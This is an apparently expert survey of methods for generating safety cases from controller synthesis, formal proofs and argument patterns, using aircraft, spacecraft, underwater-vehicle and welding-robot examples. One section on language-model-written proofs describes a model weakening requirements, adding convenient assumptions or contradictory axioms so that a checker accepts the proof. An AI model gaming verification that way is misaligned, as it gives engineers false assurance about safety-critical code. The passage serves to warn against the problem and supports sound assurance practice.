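The program attaches a claim to a node because the node's name matches, and nothing tests whether the claim is true of that node. For example, one of Timperley's entries gives every `one_smaller` node the claim that the next fuzzy set down is an appropriate output, but the domain theory defines `one_smaller` as requiring only a smaller word. The program usually arrives at the adjacent word, but the A320 rules include one that lowers the throttle from "full" to "large" and another that lowers it from "full" to "medium". Timperley did not generate cases for these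 two rules. If he had, each case would have contained an argument for lowering the throttle by one step, attached to a rule that lowers it by two or three.

Those two rules have the same input state as one of the rules he did choose. When the throttle is "full", the climb is "full" and the height to go is "none", separate rules in the list give the outputs "huge", "large" and "medium". Timperley hopes that a complete set of cases could demonstrate determinism. A fuzzy controller might still blend the three outputs into one repeatable setting, but then none of the three cases would describe what the throttle does. Each case would look sound on its own, so a reviewer would find the conflict only by comparing them.

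He makes a similar claim for coverage, the share of relevant input states for which the controller's action is known and argued for. A set of cases would list the states that have a rule, but it would not show whether a state without a rule is harmless.

Names also don't distinguish serious actions from trivial ones. The three cases receive the same 23 texts, so a rule that shuts off the glider's power has the same safety argument as one that slightly reduces an airliner's throttle from full. Timperley acknowledges how similar the cases are and expects a richer domain theory to produce more variety. He also points out that authors can write entries for particular values. For example, an entry for `reduce(throttle,none)` could require evidence that power returns quickly enough when the pilot or autopilot commands it.

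Such entries would be of limited help, because each can match only one node. Many hazards come from a combination of circumstances, such as cutting the power while flying slowly and close to the ground. The throttle rules do not use altitude or airspeed as inputs, so their trees contain no node that could lead anyone to consider either. The program starts from the words in a control rule, rather than from the aircraft as a hazard analysis would, and finds only the concerns that somebody has linked to those words.

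Timperley compares his method with principles for software safety that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly proposed in 2013. Under these principles, engineers must define requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down, and meet them. They must also identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, and establish confidence that matches the risk. Timperley relates his method mainly to the principle about hazardous behaviour, because the cases show the reasons for each rule. He accepts that the method does not identify system hazards, and he leaves that task and the breakdown of requirements to other work. He also says that nobody has established how much confidence the generated cases deserve.

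He thinks the domain theory might help show that the software meets its requirements, because an engineer could sometimes use it to prove that a whole class of rules can never arise. For example, the rule for `reduce` accepts a new setting only if it is lower than the present one, so no rule deduced from it can raise the throttle. This kind of argument seems stronger than a separate case for each rule, since it also covers rules that the program has not derived yet. It can also produce unwelcome results, since the same domain theory allows a rule that cuts the power altogether.

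### What the skeleton is worth

Timperley's main reply to these weaknesses is that the output is only a skeleton. He describes the generated cases as fragments of a larger argument and expects people to inspect every one. On those terms, including an unwritten study is useful provided that the diagram shows it as work still to be done.

Timperley's other reply is that safety engineers and control experts would have to talk to each other early in the project, when mistakes are easy to correct, because the entries in the safety domain theory must refer to the predicates of the ordinary domain theory. This is plausible, and such a conversation could bring out details like the note about the height to go. However, he reports no trial involving safety engineers.

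The domain theory remains a problem, and Timperley says it needs its own assurance argument. It produces both the control rule and its explanation, so a mistake by the expert would lead to an unsafe rule and a derivation that appears to justify it. The safety domain theory would not detect the mistake and would still add its usual claims. Timperley also wants separate justifications for the rule generator and the fuzzy controller.

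Timperley did not measure the certification effort with or without the generated safety cases, so it is hard to say how much work the method saves. The 14 entries could annotate all 73 rules listed for the two aircraft, which is far quicker than drawing 73 diagrams by hand, but an engineer would be unlikely to draw that many nearly identical diagrams. She could write the common claims once, in a single argument about the whole rule base, and attach the derivations as supporting material. The generated cases would probably be worth using only if the safety domain theory were specific enough to make them differ.

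He demonstrated the method on three rules and did not test it with certifiers. He called for a more realistic case study, but none appears to have been published, and no other group appears to have used the method since. The 2016 article on analogy by Timperley and colleagues does not develop the safety cases.

The nearest later work, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), describes a program that starts from the opposite end, with an existing assurance case, and translates its elements into logical rules. A reasoning system called s(CASP), based on answer set programming (ASP), then uses general rules with exceptions to try to prove that the case has certain properties. The aim is to automate part of judging whether an argument is coherent and its evidence relevant, a task Timperley's program leaves entirely to people. Such a check might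 catch the claim about "the next fuzzy set down" on a rule that skips a step, if someone had also defined "next" in logic.

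## Deriving the safety case from a proof of the code

Between 2008 and 2011, Nurlida Basir, Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer derived safety cases from the formal verification of spacecraft software. Timperley's program attaches safety claims without checking whether they are true, but in this approach a machine checks them, provided someone can state them as logical formulas about the code. Some of the spacecraft code came from AutoFilter, a system built at NASA's Ames Research Center to synthesise programs that estimate a vehicle's state from its sensor readings. The commercial generator Real-Time Workshop produced the rest from Simulink diagrams.

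### From a safety policy to a verification condition

The verification uses Hoare logic, whose basic statement is a triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before the command C runs, and C terminates, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 5} x := x * 2 {x > 0} is correct, though {x = 10} would be a more informative final condition. This is called partial correctness because a triple doesn't guarantee that the command terminates. A controller stuck in an endless loop would satisfy every such triple, even though the throttle stayed where it was.

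A safety property describes something the program must never do, such as read a variable before giving it a value. A safety policy is the set of Hoare rules for showing that a program has the property. In this example, the policy pairs each variable x with a shadow variable, x_init, which exists only in the analysis and records whether x has a value yet. The ordinary rule for an assignment works backwards, so whatever must be true of x after `x := E` must be true of E before it. *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code* (Basir, 2010) gives the policy's version of this rule, which also marks x as having a value and requires every variable in E to have one.

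Here is an invented fragment that adjusts an aircraft's thrust once per control cycle:

```
1  error  := target - speed
2  change := gain * error
3  thrust := thrust + change
```

A program called a verification condition generator starts at the end and works back, collecting the variables that need a value at each point:

| Just before | These need a value | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | thrust, change | Line 3 reads both |
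| Line 2 | thrust, gain, error | Line 2 supplies change but reads gain and error |
| Line 1 | thrust, gain, target, speed | Line 1 supplies error but reads target and speed |

Suppose the engineer has stated that target, speed and gain have values when the fragment starts. The verification condition is then:

target_init ∧ speed_init ∧ gain_init ⇒ thrust_init ∧ gain_init ∧ target_init ∧ speed_init

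The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". No theorem prover can prove this formula, because nothing to the left of the arrow concerns thrust. The failure points to a real defect, since in the first cycle line 3 reads a thrust setting that nothing has supplied. The engineer can either add an earlier line that supplies it or assume that some start-up code does. The proof succeeds either way, but with the assumption it depends on code that hasn't been verified, and the safety case should show that.

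Loops need an invariant, a formula that is true at the start and end of every pass. For a loop that fills an array, the invariant might be that every element up to the current index has a value. The verification condition generator turns the invariant into three conditions: it holds on entry, each pass preserves it, and on exit it implies what the following code needs. AutoCert, which recognises a code generator's idioms, infers these annotations. It finds where the code uses a piece of safety-relevant information and traces back to where that information is established. A wrong invariant does not weaken the assurance, because it only leads to a condition that the prover cannot prove.

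The same method covers properties from the application domain. For example, AutoCert can check that a matrix is symmetric or that a velocity is in the right coordinate frame. A program that gets these wrong may steer a spacecraft using incorrect values without crashing.

### An argument that follows the verification

In *Constructing a Safety Case for Automatically Generated Code from Formal Program Verification Information*, Basir, Denney and Fischer (2008) based the structure of their first argument on the steps of the verification. They began with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The unwanted event was that the code violates the property although the certification system reports that it is safe. This can happen if the analysis misses an unsafe place in the program or draws the wrong conclusion about a place it has examined.

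They did not know what the generated code would control, so they counted every violation of the property as a hazard. They call this conservative. It does count harmless violations as hazards, but it leaves out all the ways a program can cause harm without violating the property. For example, the Schiphol autothrottle would have passed the check above because its height input had a value, −8 feet.

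The argument has three tiers, shown here for a program that AutoFilter generated from a model called `quaternion_ds1`:

1. The top tier defines "safe" as never reading a variable before it has a value. It reduces the safety of the program to the safety of every read of every variable.
2. The middle tier takes the variables one at a time, and then each place where the program reads them. The diagram lists three such places for the array `xhatmin`.
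3. The bottom tier follows the paths through the program that lead to one read. It argues that earlier lines give the variable a value (lines 154–159 and line 288 in the case of `xhatmin`), that nothing on the way undoes this, and that the results from all paths together are sufficient. Each branch ends in numbered verification conditions, with their proofs as evidence.

The record fits the argument much better here than in Timperley's cases, because each claim concerns a particular line of code and has its own proof. In 2008 the authors still filled in the structure by hand, using information the tool had logged. Basir later automated this step, according to her thesis.

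The argument relies on the assumption that the lists of variables, reads, paths and verification conditions are complete. This matters because the fault tree includes a missing item from any of these lists among the causes of an undetected violation. According to the paper, a tool could easily check the lists of variables and reads. Checking the paths and conditions would probably mean repeating part of the analysis.

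The top tier also includes the goal that the safety policy adequately represents the property. The paper leaves this goal and the correctness of the condition generator to a separate safety case about the tools. It states that the verification works on an intermediate form of the code and does not cover termination.

### Covering a proof with GSN fragments

In that argument, each proof serves as evidence, but its reasoning is not shown. Reviewers would find the proofs hard to follow because theorem provers produce long chains of tiny steps in a notation made for machines. Denney and Venkatesan had earlier addressed this by generating text explanations from safety proofs. Text suits a code review, but a diagram makes it easier to see which claim depends on which assumption.

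Basir, Denney and Fischer (2009), in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, therefore converted the proofs themselves into GSN. They used natural deduction, a style of proof that is fairly close to human reasoning and has separate rules for "and", "or", "if" and "for all". The proof is a tree with the theorem at the top. At each step, the conclusion becomes a goal, the premises become the goals below it and the rule becomes the strategy between them. Every rule has its own GSN fragment, so a program can cover the whole tree piece by piece. These are some of the fragments:

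| To prove | Strategy | Goals below |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Argue over each part | A; B |
| C, when A or B holds | Argue over each case separately | A or B; C assuming A; C assuming B |
| If A then B | Suppose the premise is true | B, with a justification node recording A as a hypothesis |
| B, by way of A | Use an implication to reduce the goal | A; if A then B |
| A for every x | Argue over an arbitrary element | A for a new object t, with a justification node recording the choice of t |

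Suppose the engineer repaired the thrust fragment by assuming that start-up code supplies a thrust setting. Leaving out target and speed for brevity, the fragments produce this:

```
Goal: If start-up supplies thrust and gain, both have values
└─ Strategy: Suppose the premise is true
   ├─ Justification: Both parts of the premise serve as hypotheses
   └─ Goal: Thrust and gain have values
      └─ Strategy: Argue over each part
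         ├─ Goal: Thrust has a value     (engineer's hypothesis)
         └─ Goal: Gain has a value       (engineer's hypothesis)
```

The proof is trivial, but the diagram now shows a reviewer that the result depends on start-up code that nobody has verified.

The prover receives the axioms of the domain theory (here, formulas about arithmetic, arrays and matrices), the engineer's assumptions and the conditions taken from the program as one set of premises, but most proofs use only some of them. The method therefore works through the finished proof from the leaves upwards, keeps the premises that the proof uses, and lists the others in a separate justification. It also marks the premises that came from the engineer.

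One such hypothesis, from an attitude control system, was `has_unit(0.7, ang_vel)`, meaning that the number 0.7 in the code is an angular velocity. The prover had accepted this as an axiom. The safety case shows it as a claim, with a note that it comes from the engineer's file, but then supports the claim with a solution node stating that the axiom is valid. This makes an assumption look as if it had evidence. An assumption node or an undeveloped goal would have been more accurate.

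### One proof in detail

Basir works through a complete proof for AutoFilter code. It shows that the element of `xhatmin` in row 3 and column 0 has a value at one point in the program. Muscadet, a theorem prover based on natural deduction, proved this in 17 rule applications. The full safety case for this one condition has 20 goals and 19 strategies.

Basir shortened the argument by removing Muscadet's book-keeping steps, such as the one that replaces a function call with a name for its result. A run of identical steps can also become one node with a count. She merged the chain of comparisons that proves 3 ≤ 5 by way of 4 into a single step called "partial order reasoning". The shortened argument has 13 goals and 11 strategies. She chose the essential steps by hand and kept the original proof for checking.

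Reading the example's hypotheses also reveals a contradiction. As printed in the thesis, they include both pv5 ≤ 0 and pv5 > 0, where pv5 is a program variable. Contradictory hypotheses imply anything, so a prover could have "proved" that the element has a value whatever the program did. The contradiction need not be an error, since a condition generator can also produce conditions for paths that the program can never take. The list of hypotheses Muscadet used includes pv5 > 0 but not pv5 ≤ 0, so the proof did not rely on the contradiction.

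The list is also less helpful because it contains the hypotheses that this particular proof used, which may be more than the result needs. One of the other premises already states that this part of `xhatmin` has values, and the result follows from that premise without pv5. Muscadet found a longer proof that used pv5 > 0, so the safety case presents pv5 > 0 as an external assumption for a reviewer to check.

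Basir and colleagues regard proofs from contradictory premises as the main hazard their method addresses. A proof checker would not detect the contradiction, because it confirms that each step obeys the rules, and every step of such a proof does. They add that errors in theorem provers are very rare, whereas errors in domain theories are much more common. Their diagrams make such errors easier to find, but a person still has to read the hypotheses and see that they conflict.

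### An argument along the model hierarchy

The arguments so far concern low-level properties of code. Spacecraft engineers think in terms of components and signals, and Basir, Denney and Fischer (2010) organised a third argument around these in *Deriving Safety Cases for Hierarchical Structure in Model-Based Development*. Their example is a navigation system that Real-Time Workshop generated from a Simulink model. It has three components: Decision Logic computes a status value, Frame Conversion converts between coordinate frames, and State Determination calculates the position, attitude and related quantities.

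The verification covered two requirements. The signal `quat3` must describe the rotation from an Earth-centred inertial frame, which does not turn with the Earth, to a frame fixed to the vehicle's body. The signal `vel2` must be a velocity in the inertial frame, written `vel2 :: vel(ECI)` in the tool's notation. Such checks are useful because the model and code contain only numbers, and the units and frames appear, if at all, in comments and names.

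AutoCert traced each requirement backwards through the code to find the parts of the system that contribute to it. The first requirement depends only on Frame Conversion, while the second depends on State Determination, which relies on Frame Conversion for the variable `Quat4`. Neither requirement depends on Decision Logic. AutoCert therefore derived a new requirement that `Quat4` must describe the rotation from a local north-east-down frame to the body frame. In this way, an assumption of one component becomes a requirement on another, until only assumptions about the system's inputs are left.

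For each requirement, the safety case has three goals:

- The formula is an appropriate formalisation of the English requirement. The evidence is the documentation of the domain theory.
- The variable in the code represents the intended signal in the model. The tool cannot work this out, so a reviewer has to check a list of matching names.
- The formula holds for the code. The argument for this goal runs along the components and down to the verification conditions.

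The component-level case for Frame Conversion makes explicit four assumptions about inputs: that one signal describes the rotation from the body frame to a "wander azimuth" frame, and that three others are the platform azimuth, the true heading and the longitude. An engineer can check each assumption against an interface document, which is far easier than reading the proofs. However, the assumptions specify what the signals represent but not how accurate they are, so a heading sensor that is ten degrees out would still satisfy the assumption about true heading.

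The argument also assumes that no requirement is used as an assumption, since that could make the reasoning circular, and that all the assumptions are consistent. The paper suggests using a theorem prover to check consistency. A prover can expose a contradiction, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists.

Because AutoCert recovers this structure from the code, the argument also provides a check on the code generator. The study covered only nominal behaviour, not component failures. The component-level cases, which make up most of the whole safety case, were generated automatically, but the work of joining them to the system-level case was unfinished. The paper reports no total number of nodes or conditions, only that such cases quickly become too large to develop by hand.

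### Adding evidence that is not a proof

In 2011, Basir and colleagues published a safety case that combines these arguments for an attitude subsystem and adds evidence that no prover can supply. The engineer records this evidence in a certification file, along with the assumptions and requirements, and the generator attaches each entry to the right node.

One entry contains the assumption that `ATT_Mode` is greater than zero, with the justification that the verification considers only the nominal case, in which the attitude subsystem is active. Another identifies the constant 7.29212 × 10⁻⁵ as an angular velocity, with a note that five decimal places are accurate enough. The safety case reproduces both reasons, but nothing in the process tests whether they are good ones.

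The file can also supply evidence for what the proofs assume. The code calls a library function that calculates a rotation matrix, and there is no model of that function to verify. The safety case therefore cites tests of the function against its specification and an expert's inspection of the results. It likewise supports an axiom about transposing matrices with tests against a reference implementation, and uses simulation data to support an assumption that a signal stays within its range. A branch of the safety case that looks purely mathematical can therefore end in someone's judgement about a test, which is much better than ending in an axiom that nobody has questioned.

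At its top level, the safety case assumes that the proofs can treat floating-point numbers as exact and ignore process scheduling without affecting safety. Both simplifications could matter in a controller, because rounding errors can accumulate over many cycles and a correct command may be useless if it arrives late. Stating these assumptions helps reviewers, but the case contains no argument for either.

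The printed version probably contains a copying error. In one goal, a variable describes the rotation from the inertial frame to the body, but the goal below it gives the rotation from the north-east-down frame. The 2010 paper has the second claim, with the same line numbers, for a different variable. The authors mention that they edited the generated diagrams for presentation. The guarantee that the proofs gave the original does not extend to a hand-edited copy, even if it looks the same.

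Basir had also planned a combined case in her thesis, in which she no longer presented proofs rule by rule. Such diagrams grow very large even after shortening, so she replaced the whole tree with a single strategy, "automated theorem proving", and kept only the axioms and external assumptions below it. This seems the right decision, because in the worked example the hypotheses were informative, but a reviewer could learn very little about the spacecraft from most of the steps between them.

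### Whether a proof makes a good argument

If a proof's premises are true and the tools are sound, the code has the stated property on every run that terminates, including runs that no tester would think of. Formal methods count as the strongest form of evidence under UK Defence Standard 00-56, according to Basir, whereas the aviation guideline DO-178B treats them as a complement to testing.

The remaining doubt moves elsewhere. Basir, Denney and Fischer (2009), in *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code*, themselves warn that proofs are "no panacea". The parts of their system are not equally dangerous when they are wrong:

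| Part | Effect of a mistake | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred annotations, such as loop invariants | A condition becomes impossible to prove | The prover has to establish them as well |
| Formal requirement or safety policy | The proof establishes the wrong thing | Review against the English requirement |
| Condition generator | A condition is missing or wrong | Left to a separate safety case |
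| Theorem prover | The proof is invalid | A proof checker |
| Axioms of the domain theory | A valid proof supports a false claim | Tests and expert inspection |
| Engineer's assumptions | The proof does not apply to the real vehicle | Whatever justification the engineer gives |

People write the requirement, the axioms and the assumptions, and these three entries are the hardest for a machine to protect from error. They are also where hazards enter the argument. Basir and colleagues take the safety requirements as given, for example from a hazard analysis of the whole system, so their method cannot discover a requirement that the analysis missed.

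In *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs*, Basir, Fischer and Denney distinguish between proofs as evidence and proofs as arguments. A proof can serve as evidence for one precise claim at the lowest level of an ordinary safety case. A more ambitious idea is to make the argument itself formal, so that a machine can check how the claims fit together. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has argued for moving towards this. If a machine checks the logic, reviewers can spend their time on whether the premises are true. Patrick Graydon, who has worked on assurance arguments at NASA, questions whether the benefits justify the cost, and points out that formal notation could exclude reviewers who know the system well but do not read logic.

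The work on AutoFilter and Simulink gives each side some support. Tracking hypotheses mechanically revealed assumptions that a reader would easily have missed, which is the kind of help Rushby hopes for. But the tree of inferences was too detailed to serve as an argument, and the translation from English requirements to formulas still needed human review. The work provides little evidence about real reviewers, because showing an assumption in a diagram does not establish that anyone will notice it. Basir presented the work at conferences and to GSN users, and applied the method to code from NASA projects, but she describes the evidence for wider practical use as somewhat inconclusive.

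A project that has such proofs should probably use them as evidence for narrow claims about the code, and focus its argument on the requirement, the axioms and the assumptions.

### Code and proofs written by language models

Language models can also write programs together with specifications and proofs, in languages whose tools check the result. In principle, this suits the proof route well, because the checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. For the same reason, Basir, Denney and Fischer did not rely on trust in the code generator.

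AutoCert relies on regular idioms in the code to infer annotations, so a language model could be especially useful for proposing loop invariants for less regular code. As with AutoCert's own annotations, a wrong invariant would lead to a failed proof, which wastes time but doesn't create false assurance.

Requirements and assumptions need much stricter control. In the thrust fragment, a model asked to make the proof succeed could add the missing line, but it could also assume that start-up code supplies the thrust, weaken the requirement, or introduce an axiom that contradicts another. The checker would accept the proof in each case. A project should therefore set the requirements, axioms and permitted assumptions before the model starts, prevent the model from changing them, and have an engineer decide on any new assumption it requests.

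The safety case would also need a clear record linking the requirement to the lines of code. AutoCert logs which lines establish and use each piece of information, and the three-tier argument is built on that log. A proof written by a model might be valid but lack such a record, so the project would have to require one as part of the output and check it separately.

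## Filling an argument pattern from the synthesis model

Basir and colleagues built each argument from the proofs of one particular program. But many safety cases repeat the same reasoning across systems, with only the names, numbers and results changing. An engineer can write that reasoning once as an argument pattern, a safety-case template with placeholders, and have a program fill it in for each system. If the controller is synthesised from a model, the program can take much of the text from that model.

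### The filling procedure

In GSN, curly brackets mark a placeholder, and a small triangle under the node warns that it still contains one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. An engineer writes the pattern and decides which parts repeat, such as one claim for each hazard.
2. She links each placeholder to a kind of element in the model or in a design document, such as a column of the hazard table.
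3. A program reads those elements, copies the repeating parts as often as necessary and inserts the text.
4. A verification tool checks the claims that have a formal version, and the program attaches the results as solutions.

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Generation of Hazard-driven Arguments and Formal Verification Evidence for Assurance Cases*, did this for an underwater robot with a control model in RoboChart. Their program reads a spreadsheet of hazards, causes, safety requirements, and verification and validation activities with their evidence. The pattern has the same levels as the spreadsheet, so a claim about a hazard rests on claims about its causes, and those rest on claims about safety requirements. Other claims come directly from the RoboChart model. They illustrate the route from table to evidence with one requirement:

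| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Entry in the hazard table | Operator can obtain the system control when required |
| Claim in the pattern | The safety requirement {requirement} shall be implemented |
| Formal assertion | The state "Operator Control" is reachable |
| Evidence | The formal verification result is true |

Inserting the requirement into the claim is mechanical, but turning the claim into an assertion loses most of its meaning. The requirement is that the operator gets control every time she needs it, whereas the assertion is only that a state is reachable, meaning that at least one run of the system leads to it. A robot that handed over control once at start-up and ignored every later request would satisfy the assertion. A model checker could check a stronger version, such as "every request for control leads to the operator having control", but somebody has to notice that the weaker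 one is not enough.

The spreadsheet can also introduce errors, because the program assumes that a row without a hazard number belongs to the last hazard named above it. If someone sorts the rows or inserts one in the wrong place, a cause ends up under the wrong hazard, but the argument is still well formed.

Retouniotis (2020), in *Model-Connected Safety Cases*, fills patterns from the system's architecture and from safety integrity levels, which safety standards use to grade how rigorously engineers must develop a component. The user supplies the pattern. His method links the argument to models of how components fail, and a program allocates the levels to components before it generates the argument. The case study is based on the brake system of the Boeing 787. A level specifies only how much assurance a component needs, so the argument still requires separate evidence that the component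 has achieved it.

### A vehicle that completes its own argument

Some placeholders have no value until the controller is running. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, deal with these in a method called ENTRUST. One of their examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as its salinity. The controller chooses the vehicle's speed and which sensors are on, and it has four requirements:

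- **R1:** The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- **R2:** The sensors use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
- **R3:** If several configurations meet R1 and R2, the controller uses the one with the lowest cost, which rises with energy use and falls with speed.
- **R4:** If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, it reduces the speed to zero.

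Engineers settle the controller's logic before the mission by completing templates for four timed automata (state machines with clocks), which monitor the vehicle, analyse changes, plan a response and carry it out. The model checker UPPAAL then verifies R4 and nine general properties, such as the absence of deadlock. A virtual machine runs the automata directly, so the safety case needs no argument about generated code, but it does depend on the tests of the virtual machine.

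R1 to R3 depend on how the sensors perform at sea, so the controller checks them during the mission. It models each sensor as a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with random transitions at known average rates. Sensor number i takes measurements at a rate rᵢ, and each one is accurate with a probability pᵢ that depends on the vehicle's speed. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates totals over time. For a speed of sp metres per second, 10 metres take 10/sp seconds, and R1 becomes:

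expected number of accurate measurements in 10/sp seconds ≥ 20

In one simulated mission, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3's rate dropped from four measurements a second to one. The controller analysed 147 configurations (seven combinations of sensors, each at 21 speeds) and discarded those that failed R1 or R2. Of those left, the configuration with the lowest cost used sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

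This choice is easy to check roughly by hand. The two sensors take five and four measurements a second, or about 28 in the 3.1 seconds it takes to travel 10 metres, so the configuration meets R1 if at least 71% of the measurements are accurate. The sensors use about 77 joules in that time, not counting the energy for switching sensors on and off.

The controller then uses the results from PRISM to complete its own safety argument. This is how part of the pattern fills up, with the texts shortened:

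| Node | Pattern | Before the mission | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | {Configuration} | {Configuration} | Sensors 1 and 2 on, sensor 3 off, 3.2 m/s |
| Goal | {Requirement} is achieved in {configuration} | R1 is achieved in {configuration} | R1 is achieved in this configuration |
| Solution for that goal | {Verification result} | {Verification result} | PRISM result for R1 |
| Goal | {Requirement} is achieved | R4 is achieved | Unchanged |
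| Solution for that goal | {Verification result} | UPPAAL result for R4 | Unchanged |

Automation covers only the last column. People fill in the pattern as far as possible before the mission, assemble the controller and deploy it. They also have to develop the Markov models from scratch for each application. This division of labour seems sensible, because nobody could fill in the last column by hand while the vehicle was under water.

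Changing configuration helped in the simulations. If the vehicle had kept its initial configuration, it would have taken only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the sensor failures that mattered. The analysis took less than 1.5 seconds of computing time, within the two-second limit, but this time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

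### What the vehicle's argument leaves out

The formula for R1 constrains an average, but the English requirement applies to every 10 metres. If measurements arrive at random, as the model assumes, a configuration with an expected value of exactly 20 would fall short on nearly half of all 10-metre stretches. PRISM would still report that the configuration meets the formula, and the completed argument would contain the claim that R1 is achieved. Missing a few salinity readings may not matter much, but using an average would be a serious mistake for a requirement such as keeping a minimum distance from a diver.

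R4 also changes when it is translated into a formula. According to the formula, an analysis that takes more than two seconds always eventually leads to a plan with zero speed, but there is no deadline for the vehicle to stop. Calinescu and colleagues leave the timing of the vehicle's response, and the derivation and formalisation of the requirements, to other parts of the overall safety case.

The vehicle's controller reacts only to changes in measurement rate. A sensor that kept its rate but became inaccurate would not trigger a new analysis, so the existing argument would remain in place. The altimeter in the Schiphol accident failed in a similar way.

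The controller uses the same Markov model to choose a configuration and to justify the choice, so an error in the model would affect both, as with Timperley's domain theory. An independent check, such as counting the accurate measurements the vehicle actually takes, would be more convincing than a second run of PRISM.

Calinescu and colleagues expect auditors to read past and present versions of the argument, and operators to use it when approving major changes. Their underwater vehicle cannot stay in contact with an operator during a mission, so its argument is mainly useful after the mission. Their own team evaluated the generated arguments against published guidelines, and they note that nobody had yet tested the method in real-world scenarios.

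### A safety controller for a welding robot

ENTRUST starts from requirements that somebody else has derived, while work on a welding robot in a British factory starts one step earlier, with the hazards. *YAP* (2020), named after the software tool it presents, describes the working cycle. A robot arm takes a workpiece from a bench, welds it with a spot welder and brings it back, and an operator swaps it for a new one. A separate safety controller monitors for dangerous situations, such as the operator standing close to the active welder, and can stop the machines or signal the operator to leave.

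Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, synthesise this controller from a Markov decision process. In such a model, each state offers one or more actions, and each action leads to new states with given probabilities. A policy chooses an action for every state, and the safety controller is the part of the policy that responds to hazards. The engineers state two kinds of requirement:

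- Constraints, such as keeping the probability of an accident below a threshold and the probability of a timely response above one.
- Objectives, such as causing the operator the least nuisance or making the process as productive as possible.

The synthesis searches for a controller that does best on the objectives while satisfying the constraints. Objectives are needed even when profit doesn't matter, because a robot that never moved would satisfy almost any limit on accidents.

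For the hazard of an operator close to the active welder, the model includes three probabilities. The operator enters the cell in 10% of cases despite knowing that the machines are active. The range finder, a rotating laser that measures how close a person is, misses 5% of entries. An accident follows in 20% of the cases in which the controller does not detect the hazard or reacts too late. Multiplying the three gives one accident in a thousand opportunities to enter, if everyone who enters also goes up to the welder. This estimate is much cruder than the model checker's calculation, but it shows the effect of an error in the inputs. If the range finder missed 10% of entries instead of 5%, the risk along this path would double.

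People have to supply those probabilities, along with the hazard analysis and the model of the process. They also estimate scores for each response by hand, such as a disruption score of 9 for an emergency stop that switches the machines off and 7.5 for a stop that leaves them idle. Different scores could lead to a different controller, so a safety case should record where the scores came from.

The output of the synthesis is a controller and not a GSN argument, but the model contains most of what a pattern would need. A pattern for this cell could fill its placeholders like this:

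| Placeholder | Element of the model | Text for this hazard |
|---|---|---|
| {Hazard} | Description of the hazard | Operator close to the active welder while the robot is working |
| {Real condition} | Condition on the state of the world | The operator is at the weld spot during welding |
| {Detected condition} | Condition on the sensor reading | The range finder reads "close" during welding |
| {Response} | Action that the chosen policy takes | For example, leave both machines idle and tell the operator to leave |
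| {Result} | Output of the model checker | Probability of an accident under the chosen policy |

The model distinguishes the real condition from the detected one, which is a considerable strength. In the autothrottle example, the undeveloped goal about the altimeter covers this difference, whereas here the model includes it from the start. The pattern could then require evidence for the range finder's 5% failure rate.

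The published listings also contain an error that such a program could copy into the argument. The 2021 preprint describes the detector for this hazard as a "light barrier", but the detector's condition reads the range finder, which is the right sensor according to the accompanying text. If the program copied the description, the argument would require evidence about the wrong device. Filling the placeholder from the condition that the controller executes would be safer.

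Whether the argument is filled from the hazard table or from the synthesised policy matters even more. When an operator is close to the welder, the table requires the controller to switch the welder off. Gleirscher and colleagues generalise the table's requirements to give the synthesis more options. One option is "hand-guided welding", which changes the safety mode but does not switch off the welder. If the synthesis selected this option, an argument filled from the table would describe a response that the controller does not make.

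Requirements can also change between versions of a project. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020), the machines may resume after someone has entered the safeguarded area only when that person has left and acknowledged the notification. The 2021 table no longer mentions the acknowledgement. There may be a good reason for the change, but a program would fill the pattern equally well from either table, and only a reader who compared them would ask about it.

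### From the verified model to the robot

A model checker verifies the abstract controller, so the safety case also needs an argument about the code. Gleirscher and colleagues translate the controller into executable code automatically and run it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the work cell. They reuse properties from the model checking to monitor the running code, and add randomised tests that must cover specified sets of states. Covid-19 restrictions limited their access to a physical replica of the cell in Sheffield. They report high levels of freedom from accidents and a more useful process. How well these results apply to real operators depends on how accurately the simulated operator represents them.

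*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses the code more thoroughly. The method generates a test reference along with the code and derives a test suite from that reference. If certain assumptions about the implementation hold, passing the whole suite shows that the code is totally correct. A safety case that cites this result should therefore include those assumptions as claims. To check that the tests are strong enough, the researchers deliberately change the code and see whether the suite detects the changes. The suite covers only the controller, and testing the controller together with the robot, the welder and simulated people is a separate stage.

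### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

In synthesis from logical formulas, the requirement often has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its goals". In logic, such a statement is also true when the "if" part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the requirement by preventing the environment from behaving as assumed, and a filled pattern can hide this problem completely.

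Suppose the welding cell had a gate that the controller could lock. An operator who is inside cannot leave while the gate is locked, and the controller must never weld while anyone is inside. The specification is:

□◇ outside ⇒ □◇ weld

The symbols □◇ mean "again and again, without end". The engineer assumes that the operator keeps returning to the outside, and wants the robot to keep welding. At least two controllers satisfy the specification:

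| Controller | While the cell is empty | When the operator enters | Why the formula is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Welds | Leaves the gate unlocked and waits | The robot keeps welding whenever the operator keeps coming out |
| Trapping | Welds | Locks the gate for ever | The operator never comes out again, so the assumption is false |

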